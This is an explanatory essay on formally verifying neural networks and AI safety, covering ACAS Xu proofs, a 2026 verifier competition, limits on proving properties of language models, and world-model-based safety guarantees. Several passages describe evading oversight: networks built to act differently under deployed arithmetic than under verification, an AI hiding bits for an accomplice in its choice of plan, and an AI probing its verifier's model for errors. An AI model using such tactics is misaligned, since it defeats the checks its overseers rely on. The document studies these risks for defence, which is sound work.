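Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that it might not fit on certified aircraft hardware. The table could be replaced by 45 small networks that together took up under 3 megabytes.

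Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its recommendation is the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers, whereas earlier dedicated verifiers had handled only networks with 10 to 20 units in one layer. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could still miss a fault between the tested points.

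The researchers wrote ten properties. Two require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and certain further conditions hold. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks it was tried on. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on four others. These 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, far fewer than 2^300.

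Some properties turned out to be false. One required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and 35 of the 36 networks tested violated it. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so the specification was wrong, or at least stricter than necessary. Another counterexample confirmed a real discrepancy between a network and the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining.

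Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. It monitored the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness. They also proved properties of the advice only, not that aircraft following it avoid each other, which they left for later work.

Verifiers have improved quickly since then. The 2026 competition included 186 questions based on the same ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools answered all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Part of the gain comes from graphics chips, but the methods matter too. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139.

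### The 2026 competition

Researchers have held the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition every year since 2020. An instance is one network, one property and one time limit. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, and a smaller track added 245. The table shows the top four of the thirteen tools in the main track, together with two simpler ones.

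| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics chip, and it solved 94% of the instances. Vibecheck came a close second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

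The 94% is weak evidence about neural networks in general, because the organisers and participants choose the instances. Almost a third come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights each. Scores were lower on harder sets. The best tool solved 160 of 200 instances about image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, after the proposers had removed those that plain linear relaxation could prove. It solved 38 of 60 in a set that the proposer chose for difficulty.

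The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Its 18 properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. A tiny change to one pixel should leave most units decided, so a proof may be easier than one would expect for a network this large. The vision transformer benchmark used models with at most 76,000 weights and three layers, which its proposers had shrunk to make verification feasible. Even small language models are thousands of times larger than these.

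I would be more worried about soundness than about size, if the proofs are to carry any weight in a safety case.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer to an instance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false report of a proof earns the same 10 points as a correct one.

SobolBox samples a network's inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer says these verdicts are unsound. The competition still credited it with 204 proofs, including 115 on the collision-avoidance networks, where it incurred no penalty. Those verdicts were probably all correct, but SobolBox had not checked every possible input.

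Rounding causes trouble here too, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules no longer allow any tolerance on the input, and a counterexample that needs a tolerance on the output can't overturn another tool's proof.

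A better remedy would be for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel does for mathematics. The organisers call this a longer-term goal. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker and proved that it is sound in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Until the leading tools work this way, users have to trust all of their code, including code that an AI wrote.

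### Training a network to be easy to verify

How hard a property is to prove depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute. Consider the network

$$g(x) = 0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)\bigr).$$

It gives the same output as f for every x, but intervals now give the exact answer. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the outer unit's input lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and its output between 0 and 0.5. No lines or splits are needed to show that the result is at most 0.5. Rewriting a network can also make the same property harder to prove. Relusplitter, a tool that supplied one of the competition's benchmarks, does this by producing an equivalent network with more undecided units.

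Certified training is meant to produce networks more like g. In its simplest form, the training program draws a small box around each training image and pushes the box through the network by interval propagation. It then adjusts the weights to improve the worst output within the resulting intervals, as well as the output for the image itself. This favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. The technique also extends beyond classifiers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) used a related method to cut the certified error of a sparse autoencoder by about 90%.

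Certified training makes a network less accurate, because one way to keep the ranges narrow is to make the network respond less to its input, which also makes it worse at telling images apart. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers for the competition with a recent form of certified training, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the verifier proved that no permitted change to the pixels alters the label.

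| Images and permitted change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
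| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and networks trained only for accuracy have exceeded 95% on it for years. Those networks are often larger, so the gap isn't entirely due to certified training. The table gives a cleaner comparison, in which the standard network's ordinary accuracy falls by 26 percentage points when the permitted change grows from 2/255 to 8/255. A change of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range, too small for most people to see.

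The timeouts make some of these figures hard to interpret. At 2/255 the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if every property that timed out is true, its real figure is 74.6% and the standard network's is 72.6%. We therefore can't tell from this experiment which of the two is more robust. The 2,994 timeouts across all six networks alone took about 35 days of computing.

Certified accuracy is also an average over test images. Each proof covers every permitted change to one image, so a new photograph needs a new proof, which could take 1,000 seconds and still fail. A successful proof shows only that the permitted changes won't alter the network's label, even if that label is wrong, such as "ship" for a photograph of a truck.

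## Why these proofs do not yet reach large language models

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million weights, slightly more than the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. But Ladner and Althoff report that verifiers still can't handle GPT-2 as a whole, so the number of weights can't be the only obstacle. More computing power or better engineering would remove some of the others, but not the lack of a precise definition of deception.

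### Attention makes bounds looser

An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but an attention module also multiplies together numbers that each depend on the input. For each position in the text, it computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at one position by the keys at others to get scores, converts the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. If the input can vary within a range, a verifier has to multiply one range by another to compute the scores and again to compute the average.

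Suppose two positions each have a value of exactly 10, and the verifier can bound each attention weight only between 0.2 and 0.8. The weights add up to 1, so the output is always 10. Interval propagation treats the weights as independent and gives a range from 4 to 16. If a later layer multiplies two such outputs, the true product is 100, but the computed range is 16 to 256.

A better relaxation would record that the attention weights add up to 1, and researchers have designed bounds especially for attention. Even so, Ladner and Althoff find that the bounds often become too loose to be useful as they pass through the model. They therefore treated each layer separately. For each one, they built a set containing the activations that sample sentences produced there, and proved that the output of an interpretable substitute stays within a stated distance of the layer's output for every point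 in the set. This worked for GPT-2 and for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters.

But the set is not guaranteed to contain every activation the earlier layers can produce. These proofs can be joined into one about the whole model only if every block's possible outputs fit inside the next block's set. In one test at layer 6 of GPT-2, the set was about five times too small. Splitting the problem into more cases or retraining some blocks to be easier to verify would tighten the bounds. The obstacle is therefore the amount of computation required, which can grow exponentially.

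A method that needs less computation uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. If the top label's score exceeds every other label's by more than the constant times the permitted change, no permitted change can alter the label. Murray (2026) notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that researchers have applied this method to models with billions of weights. Attention makes the method harder to use because it multiplies values that depend on the input, and a product gets more sensitive as its factors grow. A constant that covers every input an attention module might receive can be too large to prove anything.

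### Sentences and small changes

A specification for an image classifier can cover every image within a small distance of a given one, and all of these images will look nearly the same to people. Text has no equivalent, since adding a single token such as "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Someone therefore has to decide which changes to the text should not change the model's behaviour.

Checking every possible prompt individually is infeasible. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which gives 16 billion two-token prompts and more than 10^510 100-token prompts. Even a single 20-word sentence has 5^20 versions, or about 95 trillion, if each word has four acceptable synonyms.

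Ladner and Althoff avoid listing the versions by working with embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. For each word, they take the smallest convex shape that contains the embeddings of all its synonyms, and the verifier considers every combination of points from these shapes. This covers all 95 trillion sentences at once, but it also covers points between the synonyms that correspond to no word, so a proof may fail because of an input that no actual sentence produces.

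The property to be proved may also be false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word in a text with a synonym, GPT-2's prediction of the next token changed 21% of the time. Some of those changes may be reasonable, because synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing.

A model with a maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, so a proof could cover all of them given enough computation. A faster computer would not help with choosing the right set of inputs to cover.

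### Proofs about exact numbers

Most verifiers model a network as computing with exact real numbers, but chips round their results. In single precision, a common number format, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 because the format can't store 2^24 + 1. If the chip does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. Chips that add many numbers in parallel may change the order from one run to the next, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

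In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) attacked verifiers by exploiting the difference between exact arithmetic and the arithmetic a deployed network uses. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a network is harmless in exact arithmetic, so a proof about that version can be correct while the deployed version misbehaves. The attack worked on every verifier they tested. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not prevent it, because the deployed network would still use different arithmetic.

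Murray measured how much rounding matters for ordinary networks, using a formally verified Lipschitz-based certifier. Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested, but only for changes to an image between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At the sizes of change researchers normally use, a search found no false certificates for any test image.

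Murray then changed the weights of the classifier for handwritten digits so that every unit in the last hidden layer had a million added to its value and the output layer subtracted the effect. The two changes nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, but on a chip the huge intermediate values leave rounding errors that are large compared with the real signal. The altered network was 98.33% accurate, against 98.40% before, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The search found permitted changes to 24 of these images that altered the network's label. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 classifier produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

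Murray calculates a separate limit on how far rounding can move the outputs, and certifies an image only if the top label's lead is large enough to absorb that as well. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and took milliseconds per image. This suggests that rounding is mainly an engineering problem. But the solution doesn't yet extend to language models, because it covers only simple layered networks whose activation functions add no rounding of their own, whereas attention uses exponentials, which do add rounding. Szász and colleagues also argue that sound bounds for a deployed network take significantly more computation than bounds for the same network in exact arithmetic.

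### A network can be stable and wrong

Even if a verifier could prove that a large language model gives the same answer to every acceptable paraphrase of a question, that answer could still be wrong, as with the truck certified as a "ship". For images, certified accuracy deals with this by counting only those the model classifies correctly, but the correct labels come from people who looked at the pictures, and they exist only for the test set.

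A verifier could certify that a model gives the same answer however a user phrases a question, even if that answer is a lie. To rule out deception, a specification would have to refer to what the model represents as true and what it leads the user to believe. Neither is part of the model's output, and nobody knows how to define either one precisely enough for a verifier. More computing power can't remove this obstacle, although no theorem shows that a definition is impossible.

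Researchers who want guarantees about language models currently get around this by choosing a checker, a program that reads a reply and returns pass or fail. It may be a list of forbidden words, a tool that scans code for known mistakes, or another neural network. The checker's verdict then stands in for "harmful", and the checker becomes part of the trusted base.

### What researchers have proved about language models

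With a checker in place, we can ask how likely a model is to give a failing reply to a particular prompt. The model gives a probability for each token based on the tokens before it, and multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability of a whole reply. Adding up the probabilities of all the failing replies would answer the question, but with Llama's vocabulary there are more than 10^650 possible replies of 128 tokens, which is far too many to check.

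A verifier can prove a lower bound on the probability of failure without searching the whole tree of possible replies. It adds up the probabilities of the failing replies it has found, and finding more can only raise that total. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses interpretability to search for such replies. The method compares the model's activations on harmful and harmless replies, finds the direction that separates them, and extends partial replies whose activations point in the harmful direction. If the direction is wrong, the search finds fewer failing replies and the bound is lower but still valid.

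In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B which Python packages to use to hack a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three packages. Random sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful replies and gave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 9.2% for the probability of one. With the same budget, they proved that the probability was at least 4 in 100 million, so the model isn't perfectly safe by this standard. The standard is crude, because a reply that named a package only to warn against it would also count as harmful.

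A lower bound on harm can never show that a model is safe. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's reply passes a check. Its verifier repeatedly extends the most probable partial reply and checks finished ones. If replies worth 70% of the probability have passed and replies worth 5% have failed, the chance of a passing reply is between 70% and 95%. The remaining 25% belongs to replies the verifier hasn't checked yet. The method is much like branch and bound, and its bounds are valid whenever it stops.

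Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the model has more than a 10% chance of giving a failing reply, and safe otherwise. They tested five models on 300 prompts for each of three tasks, wrapping the requests in instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. On the toxic-language task, their verifier proved 54 prompts risky and 142 safe for Qwen3-4B, and couldn't settle the other 104. For Llama 3.3 70B, it proved 279 risky and one safe.

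| Work | Model size (weights) | What it bounds | Inputs covered | Type of guarantee | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues | 3 to 14 billion | probability of a failing reply, from below | one prompt | deterministic | about an hour per experiment |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, single prompts | 4 to 70 billion | probability of a passing reply, from both sides | one prompt | deterministic | about two minutes per prompt |
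| Wadhwa and colleagues, many prompts | 4 to 70 billion | share of prompts that are risky | a stated distribution of prompts | statistical, 95% confidence | under 25 minutes for 300 prompts |

These are real proofs about models of a useful size, which I would not have expected given the trouble with GPT-2. They are possible because the verifier runs the model on one prompt at a time rather than propagating a range of inputs through it. This avoids the loose bounds, but each proof covers only one prompt.

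The replies are also very short, with a limit of 16 tokens in the privacy test and 32 in the other two. In the 32-token tests, the verifier ignored any partial reply with a probability below 0.001. If a model always had two equally likely choices for the next token, every partial reply would have a probability of 1 in 1,024 after ten tokens, and the verifier would stop without having settled anything. Models are usually more predictable than that, but an agent may write thousands of tokens before it does anything that matters.

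To cover more than one prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a larger collection and applied the usual formula for a confidence interval. The result is a statistical certificate that holds with a stated probability over a stated distribution. In the privacy collection, a prompt is risky if the model is more than 10% likely to reveal an email address from the leaked Enron archive. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of these prompts are risky for each of the five models. For insecure code, it is at least 27% for each model.

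Like any result from a random sample, the certificate doesn't cover attackers who choose their own prompts. It is more useful as a warning, because a model that fails on a quarter of a published collection of prompts has a problem regardless of what else attackers try.

The method can also test whether a model's answer follows from its written reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning from two models and bounded the answers that could follow. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security checker, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, a problem that people judging the answers by reading the reasoning would have missed.

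*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes a more theoretical approach, matching types of transformer with simpler models of computation that theorists already understand. This could show what an architecture can compute, but a proof about a particular model would also have to account for its trained weights.

### Rice's theorem

Some researchers think proofs of AI safety face a deeper barrier than any of these. They usually cite a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 about properties of what a program does, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

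The proof shows that such an algorithm would also solve Turing's halting problem, by determining whether any given program M ever stops on a given input i. Call the supposed algorithm D. Assume that a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property (if it has the property, use the opposite property instead), and pick some program G that has it. Now write a new program N, which works as follows on any input x:

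1. Run M on i and ignore the result.
2. Then do whatever G does on x.

If M stops on i, N behaves exactly like G and has the property. If M never stops on i, N never reaches the second step, so it runs forever on every input and lacks the property. Running D on N would therefore show whether M stops on i. No algorithm can decide this in general, so D can't exist.

The earlier paper *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar construction. "Never gives harmful advice" is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies once someone has defined that property.

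Like that argument, the theorem rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer about every program. One can still prove a property of a single program, or build a verifier that may return "unknown" or that handles only a restricted class of programs, as the complete verifiers for ReLU networks do. The theorem also does not cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

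A language model with a limit on the length of its prompts and replies also belongs to a restricted class. It always stops and has finitely many possible inputs, so testing them all would decide any checkable property, though this would take an infeasible amount of computation. Undecidability therefore isn't the obstacle to proofs about today's language models. It becomes relevant when a model runs in an open-ended loop with unlimited memory, or writes and runs other programs.

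### Systems that halt by construction

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and conclude that developers should build systems whose properties are decidable from the start. Mainly, they require that the system always halt. A network with a fixed number of layers always halts because each operation takes a limited time. One could then check the network's output for each of the 2^L possible inputs of L bits using a "judge", a function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable.

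They acknowledge that this is intractable and suggest an easier design that runs the judge on each output as the system produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default that the judge accepts. The proof takes one line, because every output is either one the judge approved or the approved default.

An agent threatens this guarantee, because it calls the model in a loop that may never end, and the judge may never receive a final output to assess. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also propose giving the system a goal that makes it increasingly costly to continue,

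$$U(t,s) = R(s) - C(t),$$

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with time t until it exceeds every possible reward.

The counter works and is easy to build. The cost term is much less convincing. It makes halting the better choice only if the system already pursues U, and whether a trained system pursues the goal its designers gave it is the question Melo and colleagues set out to answer. The formula therefore does not mathematically guarantee halting, though they claim it does.

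The title also overstates the result, because halting makes the problem decidable but still leaves too much to compute. A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about 17,000 bits, so there are up to 2^17,000 prompts to check, whereas Melo and colleagues recommend keeping the number of states near 2^80. The filter avoids this computation by moving the difficulty into the judge, much as Tegmark and Omohundro's gatekeeper does. Anything harmful that the judge fails to recognise gets through, including a plan that an agent carries out in steps that each look innocent. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty, and that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned.

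A proof doesn't require the system to halt, either. An operating system is meant to run indefinitely, yet engineers can prove that it never writes to the wrong part of memory by showing that every step preserves this property. They can do this because someone designed the system to make such a proof possible. Melo and colleagues have a stronger case for this broader point, that developers should build systems from parts and operations that preserve the property they want. So far nobody knows how to do that for a general-purpose language model.

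Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues against the proposal in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, citing Trakhtenbrot's theorem. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure, even though checking it in any one of them is a finite task. He accepts that a single halting system can be verified in principle, but argues that an AGI needs a guarantee covering every configuration it might turn itself into. However, the theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every statement. A developer could still prove one safety property for all the configurations that a particular design allows, or reject any modification without a proof.

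## Specifying safety and modelling the world

The judge in Melo and colleagues' design receives only the system's input and output, which isn't enough to recognise most kinds of harm. For example, the command "close the drain" is harmless in a dry week but may flood a village in a wet one. Proving anything about floods requires a mathematical description of how the drain affects the water. Such a description is called a world model, and it is central to Guaranteed Safe AI, the framework Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024.

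### World model, specification and verifier

A Guaranteed Safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. The world model predicts how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world behaves as the model predicts, the verifier either proves that the AI meets the specification or puts an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

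The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate what could happen rather than underestimate it. The AI can be a network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can check its output.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety each option would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so a 5 on one isn't equivalent to a 5 on another.

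| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | trained black-box simulator | a pool of human judges | ad hoc tests |
| 2 | machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | standard tests |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written rules for limited properties | randomised tests from a template |
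| 4 | models with a proof that they simplify physics soundly | logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | automated search for failures, guided by outputs |
| 5 | none needed, because the property holds in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | the same search, guided by internal states too |
| 6 | | hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | sampling that would eventually cover every input |
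| 7 | | everything people want, in every context | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | level 7, with a formula for how much remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | a sound limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The top level for world models makes sense because some proofs, such as a proof that a program sorts any list correctly, hold whatever the state of the world.

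Dalrymple and colleagues sometimes grade world models generously. They put hand-written models at level 4 or 5 and give epidemic simulators as an example. Nobody has proved that an epidemic simulator follows from the laws of physics, so by their own definitions it belongs at level 3 at best.

Writing a safety specification is routine for some machines, such as a drone that must stay inside a safe region, but much harder for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the AI "believes" is harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. A measurable proxy for harm, such as a list of banned topics, may work well until a capable AI starts optimising against it.

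Learning the specification from human behaviour is difficult because several sets of preferences can explain the same choices. Dalrymple and colleagues note that, for most sources of data, even an infinite amount would not be enough to determine which set is right.

Specifying the whole system rather than its parts often helps. For example, engineers can specify that a self-driving car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can specify which arrangements of pixels show one.

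### Checking one action at a time

Suppose an AI controls the drain of a reservoir that overflows at 100 units of water. In the world model, rain adds between 0 and 5 units an hour, and an open drain removes 8. The system could run as follows.

1. Engineers write the world model, the specification (the level never exceeds 100) and a backup rule (open the drain). Other people audit all three.
2. The AI reads the current level and proposes an action, such as keeping the drain closed for the next hour to save water for electricity.
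3. The verifier works out every level that the model allows during that hour. From 80 units, the level could end anywhere between 80 and 85.
4. If no possible level exceeds 100, the system carries out the action. From 97 units the level could reach 102, so the verifier rejects the proposal and the backup rule opens the drain, which brings the level down to between 89 and 94.
5. A monitor compares the measured level with the prediction. If the water rises by more than 5 units in an hour, the model is wrong and the backup rule takes over.

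Opening the drain always lowers the water in this model, so the level never exceeds 100, whatever the AI proposes and however long the system runs. The verifier only has to check one hour ahead. Nora Ammann's 2025 reply to critics of the framework describes a similar design, the black-box simplex architecture, in which the verifier checks only that the AI leaves the system in a state from which a simpler controller can recover.

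This saves a lot of work, but it depends on having a backup that can reverse the damage, the way opening a drain can undo a bad decision about water. No controller can retract the genome of a virus once an AI has published it.

Even a choice among safe actions can carry a message. An AI that may pick any of 1,024 acceptable plans can send 10 bits of information to an accomplice each time it picks one. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that solution or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. For problems with many good solutions, she would accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

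### When nobody knows which model is right

A verifier can combine several world models, for example by giving each a probability based on the data. Suppose one rainfall model has a probability of 0.9 and implies that a plan causes an overflow with probability 10⁻⁶, while a second has a probability of 0.1 and implies an overflow probability of 0.01. The overall probability of an overflow is then about 0.001. A more cautious approach is to disregard the models' probabilities and require the plan to be acceptable under every model, which means using the highest overflow probability, 0.01.

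The cautious method suits anything that engineers can put bounds on but not predict. The reservoir model used it for rain, which could range from 0 to 5 units. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for human behaviour too, since an accurate model of people would itself be an AGI. The model would include a range of things a person might do, and the verifier would have to check the plan against each of them.

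Weighing all possible models exactly takes far too much computing power, so Dalrymple and colleagues hope to approximate the weighting by training neural networks to sample plausible theories, with an error that shrinks as computation increases.

Neither method helps if the truth is a model that nobody included. Let V be a violation of the specification and let A mean that the world model is adequate. Then

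$$P(V) = P(V\mid A)\,P(A) + P(V\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A) \le P(V\mid A) + P(\text{not }A).$$

Suppose the verifier proves that the reservoir overflows in a given year with probability at most 10⁻⁶ if the model is adequate, the remaining risk being that the drain jams. Suppose also that a storm too heavy for the model comes once in fifty years, so the model is inadequate in a given year with probability 0.02. The bound is

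$$P(V) \le 0.000001 + 0.02 = 0.020001.$$

A perfect proof would lower this bound only to 0.02, while a model that fails half as often would cut it almost in half. The bound assumes that every such storm causes an overflow, but even if only one in a hundred did, the storms would contribute 0.0002, which is 200 times the risk that the proof addresses.

Small errors also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues point out in a footnote that if the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, whatever happened before, a plan proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, this bound is 98% after 200 steps and 37% after 10,000. Ammann therefore favours guarantees for limited periods, after which the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

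Engineers can estimate the chance of a heavy storm from old rainfall records because errors in their model don't affect the weather. A capable AI may search for errors in the model used to check its plans, so an error rate measured in ordinary operation would be much too optimistic. If the verifier wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, and an AI can submit 10,000 different harmful plans, the chance that at least one is approved is about 63%.

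Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the worry that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI can take control only if it can predict the results of complicated plans, so if AI is that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The argument is clever, but verifying plans is a different task from carrying out an attack, because a verifier's model has to be right about every plan it approves, not just the one plan an attacker needs.

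They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and explicit assumptions are easier to criticise, but making them explicit doesn't lower the 0.02.

### Dickson's Mars lander

Andrew Dickson accepts that formal verification is useful but doubts that it will give strong guarantees against serious AI threats in the near future. The first limitation he identifies is that proofs concern systems of symbols, whereas AI acts on the physical world.

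Dickson's example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of internal bugs. The proof didn't cover parachutes, dust or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If verification removed that 20%, the failure rate would fall from 50% to about 40%.

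Ammann replies that a model doesn't have to be exact to support a guarantee about the world. A model might include only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that claim is true, anything proved from it is also true, even though the model doesn't give the exact temperature. The reservoir model is similar, since it doesn't predict how much rain will fall.

Ammann cites a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot, which learned entirely in simulation, as evidence that simple models can be good enough. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to model, but adding three simulated springs made the model accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. She acknowledges that nobody proved a limit on the error of those springs. A robot can also lose a few points because of a bad model and still win the match, but a safety guarantee cannot tolerate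 such errors.

Dalrymple, Omohundro and their colleagues argue that today's best physical theories are completely accurate within known domains, so a specification could require the system to stay within those domains. They admit that deriving usable models from these theories would take an immense amount of computation.

Dickson is right that the lander's proof covered only part of the mission. A proof can cover more, as Ammann says, if someone supplies a true limit on what the rest of the world will do. They disagree about how often anyone can supply one.

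### Perception contracts

Engineers can prove that a driverless car is safe as long as the error of the neural network that processes its camera images stays within an assumed limit, called a perception contract. They need this assumption because no formal description covers all the images a road can produce, so a verifier can't check the network on every possible road scene.

Let x be the car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, with negative values to the left. The camera network produces an estimate x̂, and at each step the car steers back by half of it:

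$$x_{\text{next}} = x - 0.5\,\hat{x} + w,$$

where w is a push from wind or a bump, never more than 0.1 metres either way. The contract is that x̂ is always within 0.4 metres of x. If the car starts a step within 0.6 metres of the centre, the steering halves its distance to at most 0.3, the camera's error adds at most 0.2 and the wind at most 0.1. That makes 0.6 again, so the car stays within 0.6 metres for as long as the contract holds.

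The proof fits in three sentences because it involves neither images nor weights. All the difficulty is now in the contract, which engineers can support only by testing. If 10,000 independent test images show no error above 0.4 metres, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such errors is about 3 in 10,000. At ten images a second, that limit still allows one every five or six minutes. A single large error need not cause a crash, but the proof no longer applies to the car once the contract fails.

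Images from a moving car aren't independent either, because low sun or fog can cause camera errors for minutes at a time. A second type of sensor, such as a laser scanner, would let a monitor check the contract during the drive. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a design for vehicles in which monitors check whether the world model's assumptions hold and, if they don't, hand over to a backup system that maintains a smaller set of safety rules.

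The car's guarantee about the road therefore holds only while its sensors are accurate enough. This is more than Dickson's lander had, but it doesn't prove that the car won't crash.

### Viruses that nobody can simulate

Dickson's second limitation is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He argues that predicting how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the virus and a human body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating that many for one year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much work, even if every cell were as simple as the one they simulated and none interacted.

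A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that he had chosen the hardest possible version of the problem. One proposal in the 2024 framework is for machines that provably can't synthesise certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating bodies. Omohundro's proposed list of permitted sequences is similarly narrow.

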